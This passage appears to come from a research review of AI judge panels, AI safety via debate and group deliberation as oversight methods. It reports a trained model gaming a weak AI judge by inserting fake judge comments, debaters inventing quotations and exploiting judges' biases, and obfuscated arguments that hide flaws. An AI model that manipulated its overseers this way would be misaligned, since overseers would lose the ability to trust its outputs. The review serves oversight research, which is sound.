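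Counting correlated votes as independent can also lead researchers to declare one AI system better than another without enough evidence. Ten judges who compare two systems on 100 outputs cast 1,000 votes, but the sample is still only 100 outputs. Hossain and colleagues drew thousands of such samples from one category of their data. In 28% of the samples, the difference was statistically significant when they counted every vote separately, but not when they counted each output once.

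### Asking one model several times

An organiser can also build a panel by asking the same model repeatedly, with some randomness in its answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited such panels on LLMBar, a set of 419 preference pairs designed to mislead judges. Errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for models in the Qwen3 family and at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and to 1.32 at a correlation of 0.7.

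Panel accuracy barely changed with size. One vote from the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority of five was right 48.2%. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was right less than half the time, and five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. The stronger evidence is that, across all the one-model panels, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 points on LLMBar and 9 on a second dataset, while those that accounted for the correlation were typically off by less than one point.

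Yang and colleagues also combined different models into panels. These panels, too, did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent, although the audit gives no error correlation for them.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested panels on a well-structured task. Small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, received a question, the reference answer and a student model's solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. The questions covered mathematics, science and general reasoning, and each judge gave 64,824 verdicts. The researchers then formed all ten possible panels of three from the five best judges.

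The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge, Phi-4, 89.55%. The gain of 0.06 points is about half the standard error of either figure, and the researchers picked the best panel after seeing all ten results. The worst panel scored 88.82%. These judges could see the reference answer and were already highly accurate, so the result is weak evidence about judges that have no reference.

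### Why did earlier work favour panels?

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), the paper that popularised AI panels, used a different baseline. It combined three smaller models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, into a "Panel of LLM Evaluators" and compared the panel mainly with GPT-4, a large model that many researchers then used as their only judge. The headline claim concerned GPT-4 alone, although Kohli describes the baseline as the average individual judge.

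The paper also lists results for each member of the panel. On three question-answering datasets, where judges decided whether an answer matched a reference, agreement with people was as follows:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

These values are Cohen's kappa. The panel clearly beat GPT-4, but so did its best member on all three datasets. The panel scored at most 0.014 higher than that member, and slightly lower on HotpotQA. Its lead was larger on a task that ranked chatbots, where its ranking correlated at 0.917 with the public's, compared with 0.883 for each of its two best members.

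GPT-4 was also sensitive to its instructions. Telling it not to overthink the comparison raised its agreement on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, so part of the panel's advantage came from GPT-4's poor instructions. The panel was still seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4, which was a good reason to use it at the time. Verga and colleagues' results are compatible with Kohli's, since a panel can outperform a popular judge without outperforming the best one available.

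### When is a panel still worth having?

Kohli could name the best judge only because the datasets had answer keys. Without labelled examples, an organiser may pick a poor one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, for example, but on MNLI it was right only 68.3% of the time, below the panel's 72.0%. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, no judge was best on all four datasets. In the tests by Laddha and colleagues, Phi-4 was the best judge of correct answers but came ninth of 16 at scoring conversations.

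Labelled examples can show which judge is better, but detecting a small difference takes many of them. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.39, it takes about 100 labelled outputs to separate a judge that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time by two standard errors. Separating 70% from 74% takes about 600. When the leading judges are that close, a panel avoids having to choose between them but requires extra calls.

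A panel does sometimes beat all its members. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models, each with three prompts, to check facts about products, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The 21 combinations had an error correlation of 0.36, so they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet none was more accurate than the panel. Three models with one prompt each scored 91.8%, while one model with three prompts scored 89.9%, so using different models helped more than rewording the prompt.

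The panel helped determine the answer key in this test. When a majority of the panel agreed with the data generator's label, as happened for 89% of the products, the researchers accepted that label without asking an expert. An expert later checked 400 of these labels and overturned 12, which suggests that the key was mostly sound. But the panel's score of 95.0% still counts its undetected mistakes as successes.

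A panel of models from different developers can also dilute a judge's favouritism towards related models. Verga and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked another version of itself second among chatbots, whereas the public ranked it fourth.

Organisations may also need several judges for reasons other than accuracy. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, mentions audit rules that require verdicts from several providers, and protection against one model failing or changing its behaviour. Shu did not test these benefits.

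Disagreement among judges can point to doubtful verdicts. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the MNLI items on which it was unanimous and 63.1% of the rest. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses misleading agreement, where judges that check facts without a reference all accept the same false claim. It sends high-risk acceptances for a further check against evidence.

### Does the loss depend on the structure of the task?

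In Shu's main experiment, seven AI judges, most of them smaller or cheaper models, assessed 3,241 programs by reading the code without running it. Their seven votes were worth 2.61 independent ones. The panel was right 82.4% of the time and its best member 87.2%. Since 80.4% of the programs were correct, someone who accepted every program would have been right almost as often as the panel.

Running a fifth of the available tests gave the right verdict 87.6% of the time and took far less time than one model call. The comparison favours the tests somewhat, because a program counted as correct if it passed the full set, so a partial set could never reject a correct program. Replacing one randomly chosen judge's vote with the test result raised the panel's accuracy to 84.3%. The effective number of votes did not measurably change, so the formula for it did not reflect the benefit of adding a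 different kind of evidence.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave AI judges a less structured task, applying written criteria to essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with people. For learners' essays, the average weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large differences more heavily, was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and human labels.

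One judge, Jev, was a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning. Even so, when Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. On six of the seven datasets, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores than people did. They may have applied a stricter standard rather than misread the work. An organiser could correct this by adjusting the scale, but not by adding judges who share the standard.

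These results do not show a clear relation between structure and shared errors:

| Task | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of code | 7 | 0.28 | 2.6 | Shu |
| Facts about products | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | Scarinci and colleagues |
| Language inference (MNLI) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| Preference pairs | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | Kohli |
| Toxicity of comments | 32 | 0.58 | 1.7 | *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* |

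The correlation for toxicity is calculated from the effective number of votes, using the formula in reverse. It is the highest in the table, and toxicity is the task that leaves people the most room to disagree. But the panels contained different models, and on preference pairs alone the correlation ranged from about 0.2 to 0.56 depending on the judges. Kohli's comparison is fairer because the same nine models did every task. Their correlation ranged only from 0.33 to 0.44, and it was highest on the preference pairs, which had fixed right answers.

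The formula also needs an answer key, so it isn't meaningful when competent people can defend different answers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* instead compares models' judgments with the full spread of human labels. By that measure, 32 models did about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would on the three language datasets, and about as well as one or two would on toxicity. If this holds for advice on a moral dilemma, a large AI panel would be a poor substitute for even a small sample of the public.

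None of these experiments tested moral advice or the severity of an omission from a clinical note. In nearly all of them, the judges chose between fixed answers or scored a short text, and in several they also had a reference answer. Kohli notes that errors might correlate differently in code review and in judgments of open-ended writing. Shu's judges read code but gave only a verdict of correct or incorrect. The experiments also didn't test whether different models overlook the same faults when they have to list everything wrong with a patch or a long research report.

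## When does a debate between AIs help the person or model judging?

Adding AI judges helps little when they make the same mistakes. In a debate, two AIs argue against each other before a single judge. Each has a reason to expose the weak points in the other's case, which is meant to give the judge better information. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions whose answers are too hard for the judge to check alone.

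### The procedure and its comparisons

A debate has four steps:

1. Both AIs receive the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which AI wins.

Only one AI can win a debate, and training rewards the winner. If training makes the AIs honest, users can read the opening answer and skip the debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither AI can say anything more that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that the AIs dispute, rather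 than everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali.

In this original version, each AI chooses which answer to argue for, and both may choose the same one. Most experimenters instead assign one AI the right answer and the other a wrong one, so they can count how often the judge picks correctly.

Researchers compare debate with two simpler procedures. In direct answering, the judge decides without help. In consultancy, the judge questions a single AI that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. If debate beats direct answering, the AIs have helped the judge. If it beats consultancy, the gain comes at least partly from having an opponent. Consultancy puts the single AI at an unrealistic disadvantage, though, because AI assistants do not normally defend a randomly assigned answer. Some researchers therefore use open consultancy, in which the AI defends its own answer.

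### Why a lie might be harder to defend than to expose

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while an honest opponent only has to find one false statement in it.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates this with a game about a photograph that the judge cannot see. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat and that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue for a dog, so he says that the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the spot. Bob needs another lie to explain this, and eventually the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice can reveal. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie successfully in informal games between people, but they did not run a formal experiment.

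A short debate can in principle settle a question that would take far too long to check in full. Suppose Alice must state how many prime numbers there are below one million and how many of them are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong. Bob, her opponent, names a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

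Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge who can only make quick calculations can check answers to problems in the class NP, where a right answer comes with a proof that is quick to verify. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems needing modest memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The researchers present this as an analogy, since real judges and AIs are not ideal algorithms. For the argument to hold in practice, several conditions have to be met:

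- The judge can correctly decide the last and smallest point in dispute.
- An honest AI can find the false step in its opponent's case.
- The evidence that the AIs reveal is genuine. Two AIs cannot usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody ever shows the coin.
- Training leads the AIs to their best strategies and keeps them there.

The only formal experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits and a judge program that saw just a few pixels. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two AIs that could see the whole image argued for different digits and revealed three pixels each, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the judge chose from ten digits without debate and only two with it, although the liar won an image if any of the nine possible lies worked. When the liar did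 not have to commit to one digit beforehand, the honest AI won only 74.4% of the time. Pixels are also ideal evidence because neither AI can fake them.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The early experiments with language used QuALITY, a set of difficult questions about long texts. Only the debaters could read the text, which imitates an AI that knows more than its overseer. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

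Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, allowed longer debates and recruited skilled debaters, many from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew they were exact. The judge could question the debaters, stated a probability for each answer after every round and chose when to stop. In consultancy, the single expert had twice the space, so that the judge could read the same amount per round.

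The researchers collected 413 sessions, some with people arguing and some with GPT-4. The judges were always people, and their accuracy was as follows:

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

With human debaters, debate was more accurate than consultancy and about two thirds as long. By the end, judges had seen only 3.5% of the story on average. With GPT-4, the two procedures did about equally well, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it argued for a wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

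The judges' mistakes also differed between the procedures. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debates, the honest debater could supply that evidence, but did not use it well in 46% of the mistakes. In a third of the debate mistakes, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer the latest argument. Even judges who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right only 88% of the time.

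In 2024, Khan and colleagues used AI debaters on the same kind of hidden text. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and the judges became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters. Debate helped less when the judge could also read the passage. That year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested weak AI judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and when the judge had all the information, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly.

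Demonstrability helps explain this pattern, since it depends on the judge both having enough information and being able to follow an explanation. A judge who cannot read the story mainly lacks information, which a certified quotation supplies in a form the judge can trust. A judge who already has the full mathematics problem needs to follow the reasoning instead, and although the debaters can explain a step, they have nothing like a certified quotation to prove it is valid.

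An opponent also tells the judge where to look. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse reviews with a single AI adviser, in which only the checks that a claim passes count as evidence and the adviser's explanations do not. In one of their examples, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them. An organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 5% chance of finding the conflict, and would have to check 19 for a 95% chance. An opposing debater who knows about the conflict can name it, so that the organiser needs only one check.

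### When the judge can see the whole task

Hidden texts are a poor model of some oversight problems. For example, a reviewer of a patch can usually read all the code and still miss what is wrong with it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this situation on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of the model, acting as the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which used the same solution but no critic.

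The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. They also read a sample of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the solution instead of summarising what others had said.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked the solution in consultancy | Judge checked the solution in debate |
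|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance. The third gain depends partly on the prompt and fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions.

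In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge checked the solution for itself less often once the critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic classifies solutions better than the judge and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to verify. This is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it. In every pairing, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment cannot show how much each one matters.

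Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, they accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy. A good critic could point to a grid that the proposed rule did not fit or an input that made the program fail, and the judge could check either one.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Showing the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement worked as well as the full debate, so the successful procedure was close to a single report from a critic. The result also suggests a cheap test to run before paying for debates, which is to check whether the critic classifies solutions with known answers better than the judge does.

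In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had less success with debate. They collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one of them was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the alternative that the researchers proposed, disagreement resolution, the two models looked for the exact point on which they differed and could adopt each other's answer. A weaker model then gave the verdict. Averaged over two pairs of models, two judges and three sets of questions, the results were:

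| Procedure | Accuracy of the verdict |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Each model argues separately, without interaction | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

One of the two models was always right, so a judge choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50%. The debates therefore gave the judges the two candidate answers but, on average, did not help them choose the right one.

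For one of the two pairs, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different strength. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with stronger ones. They suggest that stronger judges can learn from opposing arguments, while weaker ones find an agreed account easier to follow.

However, it is doubtful whether the weak judges were overseeing anything. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 such cases. Always accepting the better model's answer in each pair, without any discussion, would have given the right answer 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than disagreement resolution did. The procedure also relies on models that aim to find the truth. If both models aimed to get a wrong answer accepted, they could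 agree on it.

### Using debates to train a model

In these experiments, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a training method. Training changes the problem because a model rewarded for each favourable verdict will gradually learn what pleases the judge. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model's score rises while its work gets worse.

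Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this question with competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model is trained on rewards that another model assigns. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained, as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received the remaining share. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results, not for training.

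In ordinary training, the model soon learned to manipulate the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With debate, the model did not develop these tricks, and its accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7% on new problems. The peak was 72.6% in ordinary training and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between a weak judge and a perfect one. Preventing a collapse in accuracy probably matters more than the two extra points, since without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. The debate version also learned more slowly, with a quarter of the learning rate and half of each batch used for the critic, which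 may explain part of the delay in reward hacking.

When the researchers then weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, letting the first AI answer the critic helped, although it had made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they did not train their debaters, so the two results do not conflict.

In another test, the critic received a reward for leading the judge to the true verdict. It improved slowly, even though it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only job. Being able to identify the right verdict was evidently not enough to demonstrate it to this judge. The task may have made this harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Exposing a faulty step does not show that the answer is wrong, since faulty reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer.

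### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the prime number example, Bob can always tell which half of the range Alice has miscounted. Suppose instead that he knows her total is wrong but cannot tell which half contains the error. If he has to guess, he has a 50% chance of being right each round, so the chance that he guesses right ten times in a row is about one in a thousand, and Alice will usually win the debate with a false answer.

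In an obfuscated argument, a problem that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, a dishonest AI builds a long argument with a flaw that is very hard to find, perhaps even for the AI that built it. The honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to point to the faulty step. Refuting the lie is then much harder than telling it, so Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie fails. In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, the opponent knows the right answer but can't demonstrate it.

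*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes what the opponent has to do. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each of them is to be true. The prover can challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate then repeats on that smaller claim. The estimator can spread its doubt across the places where the flaw might be, instead of having to find it.

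Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true, and the estimator suspects that one is false but cannot tell which. It can give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only 37%, so the estimator has expressed serious doubt about the conclusion without marking any particular step as likely to be false.

The same arithmetic shows why the method has limits. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance of being correct instead of 99%, the chance that the whole argument holds rises from 37% to 90%. Hardly anyone could say which estimate is better for a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion does not depend on such small differences. Under this assumption, they prove that an honest AI can win without needing much more computing power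 than its opponent. The proof doesn't show how many real questions have stable arguments, and a prover with a correct but unstable argument may have to find a more stable one.

### Debaters who exploit the judge's errors

A judge's random mistakes favour neither side in the long run, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones. In their first attempts at debate training, Kenton and colleagues let the critic write as much as it liked. Its criticisms grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers solved this with a limit of up to 150 words, but that also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. With a weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the question. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will normally learn to exploit the judge during training unless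 researchers restrict them. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, critics also learned to win with spurious objections, although the solutions became more accurate.

Human judges have exploitable habits too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion.

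The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the four types of trick ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but each type had too few readers to establish an effect on its own. The overall figure may be higher than for typical rhetoric, because the researchers kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models. But they wrote the tricks into the instructions, and AIs that learned from thousands of verdicts might discover better ones.

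Readers were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The stories themselves may explain part of this gap, since the experiment used only four and never changed the speaking order within a story. The two figures imply that readers were right only about half the time overall. No group judged the stories without a debate, so the experiment does not show whether the debates helped or hurt.

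Irving and colleagues had already suggested several remedies for biased judges, including training, selecting people who judge well and taking a majority vote. Liu and colleagues propose a checklist that makes the judge assess the evidence for each claim before deciding. Among readers in their experiment who gave reasons for their verdict, those who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The checklist might help more people use physical evidence, but the gap may also exist because better judges pay more attention to such evidence in the first place.

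In a theoretical paper from 2026, Voudouris and colleagues argue that diverse juries could reduce the risk of systematic errors. A jury can correct one member's weakness for jargon only if most of the others do not share it. The errors of Kohli's nine AI judges overlapped so much that the judges were worth about two independent votes, which suggests that merely combining models from different companies would not prevent shared weaknesses. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested such juries along with single judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

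### Tasks without an agreed answer

Researchers have tested debate on reading comprehension, mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, expert examination questions and detective stories. All these tasks have an answer key, which the researchers needed to measure the judge's accuracy. The answers to the detective stories are the hardest to demonstrate because, as in a jury case, there is one real culprit but the evidence allows more than one interpretation.

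Debate is likely to work less well on ill-structured tasks. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a set of equations with choosing a restaurant or deciding which of two immigration policies is better for society. In the last two cases, a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer. Irving and colleagues' rule that one exposed flaw should decide a debate suits a mathematical proof, which a single false step ruins. It is less suited to advice on a moral dilemma, which usually rests on several considerations and may still be good if one of them is weak. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

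The right answer may also depend on who is asking. Michael and colleagues point out that their judges only had to guess which answer the question's writer had in mind. A real user's question can be ambiguous in ways that depend on the user's situation and values, so the debaters would have to find out about these. The debaters might also persuade the user to accept a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the user's interests.

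Few experiments have come close to such questions. Rahman and colleagues reported in 2025 that debate helped people assess controversial claims, but the researchers could still score the verdicts as right or wrong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions and measured persuasion rather than accuracy. If debaters are also more persuasive on moral advice when they argue for what they believe, a judge's verdict may partly reflect which side their training has inclined them to favour.

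A debate could still help with the parts of such a task that people can check. If a chatbot advises a user on whether to report a relative's fraud and gets the law wrong, an opposing AI can quote the statute. If an AI scribe leaves something out of a clinical note, an opposing AI could quote the missing line from the transcript. None of these experiments tested whether debate helps a judge decide how serious the omission is or how the user should weigh loyalty against honesty.

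## Should a panel discuss its verdict or vote separately?

If panel members talk before they decide, they can give each other arguments, as debaters do for a judge. A member who has found a fault can explain it, and members who know different facts can combine them. Members who vote separately can do neither, because they submit only their conclusions.

Reviewers also lose their independence when they discuss a verdict. Five independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time reach 84% by majority vote. If four of them adopt the first speaker's view, the panel is right only 70% of the time, yet its unanimous verdict will look more trustworthy than a split vote.

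### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose four reviewers have to decide whether to accept a long report by an AI agent. They all know the same three strengths, and each has also noticed a different serious weakness. With three strengths against one weakness, each reviewer votes to accept. If they pooled what they know, they would see four weaknesses and might well reject the report. Social psychologists call this a hidden profile. No voting rule can reach the better verdict here, because the votes to accept are unanimous.

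The reviewers could find it through discussion, but such groups often do not. The psychologists Stasser and Titus, who studied them in the 1980s, explained the failure with an information-sampling model. The chance that a fact comes up follows the truth-wins formula, where *n* is the number of members who know the fact and *p* is the chance that each of them mentions it. If *p* is 0.3, a fact that all four reviewers know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. On average, the reviewers would mention roughly 2.3 strengths and 1.2 weaknesses, so they could leave the meeting more convinced than before that the report is good.

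A group's beliefs about its task can affect how well it uses information that is split between its members. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) had university students read a murder mystery and then discuss it in groups. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to determine the culprit, and others believed they did not. When the critical clues were split between members, 67% of the groups that believed they had enough evidence named the culprit, compared with 35% of the others. The groups that believed they had enough evidence also talked more about the critical clues.

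An organiser could use this effect by asking a panel whether a patch ever deletes a user's files, instead of how good the patch is. Even so, a third of the problem-solving groups still missed the culprit. If the panel is advising on a moral dilemma, it would be false to say that a provable answer exists, and saying so might push members to settle on one view too soon. For any task, it is safer to have every reviewer write down their findings before the meeting, so that a fact known to only one person still appears on the list.

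AI models also have trouble with hidden profiles. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four small models ranked candidates for student body president. The facts that all four shared pointed to the wrong ranking, and each model also had private facts about one candidate. The teams' ranking errors were 66% larger than the expert benchmark. When the researchers told the teams which model knew about which candidate, the gap fell to 17%, which is small enough to be due to chance. So it may help to tell each panel member what the others have examined.

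### Do arguments win, or confidence?

If one member is right and the others are wrong, the group may adopt the right answer because of that member's argument or because that member sounds confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) separated these two causes in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* by showing people printed arguments with no sign of how confident the writer was.

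In one puzzle, Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, and Linda looks at Patrick, who is unmarried. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, though most people say it is impossible to tell. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her.

Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer to a puzzle, 65 changed their minds after reading a single argument for the right one. None of the 19 who started with the right answer switched after reading an argument for the wrong one. People who were very sure of the wrong answer were at least as likely to change as the rest. When the researchers altered the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked, only one person in 26 accepted it, so readers seem to have followed the logic and not just the wording.

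Other participants, all students, worked on the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups with a member who had been right alone adopted the right answer, although in four of them the most confident member had been wrong.

Confidence did matter in an arithmetic puzzle about a stamp collector, which Trouche and colleagues gave to ten-year-olds. Only eight of the 13 groups in which someone had found the right answer adopted it, compared with 14 of 15 for two other puzzles. Aramovich and Larson had also found that confidence influenced discussion more than correctness did. Trouche and colleagues suggest that some "correct" members in such experiments had only guessed, and so had nothing to explain. To avoid this problem, they counted an answer as right only if the person could justify it. Guessing may also explain why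 lone correct members rarely prevailed in Massolo and Traversi's experiment on logical arguments, where a guess had an even chance of being right. A reviewer who rejects an AI's output on a hunch likewise has no reasons to offer the panel.

The researchers deliberately chose puzzles on which arguments were most likely to work. They cite earlier research by Koriat on questions of perception and general knowledge, where few people can prove their answer to the others. On such questions, weighting each member's separate answer by confidence could reproduce the group's answer, with less effort than a meeting.

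### People who discussed an AI debate

Carro and colleagues tested discussion and voting on questions of roughly this kind. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three short rounds. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after reading the debate. The researchers analysed verdicts from 507 people and more than 75,000 verdicts from AI models.

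Debate raised the accuracy of single human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Part of this gain may be because these judges started unusually low, since people in the other conditions began at about 50%. Consultancy, in which only one AI argues, did not help. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Another 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, and after the discussion it was 62.2%. About 5% of people changed from wrong to right during the discussion, and about as many changed from right to wrong. In another condition, each person deliberated with two AI models that took opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

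Voting had the best results, but nobody in the experiment voted on a panel. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combined the answers they had given before any discussion. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before people read the debate and 62.5% after. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

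This 65.3% isn't directly comparable with the 57.6% for single judges, because the voting groups included people from the discussion experiments. Among single judges from the debate and discussion experiments combined, 61.3% were right after the debate. The weighted vote beat that by about four points, or three groups out of 72. The evidence that debate helped people is therefore much clearer than the evidence that voting helped further. Weighting by confidence has some separate support, since people who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time.

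The discussions probably added nothing because no member had information the others lacked, and those who were right could not prove it. The members had all read the same debate. Each question had a right answer, but the participants were not experts and were not allowed to look anything up.

### The pull of the majority on AI panels

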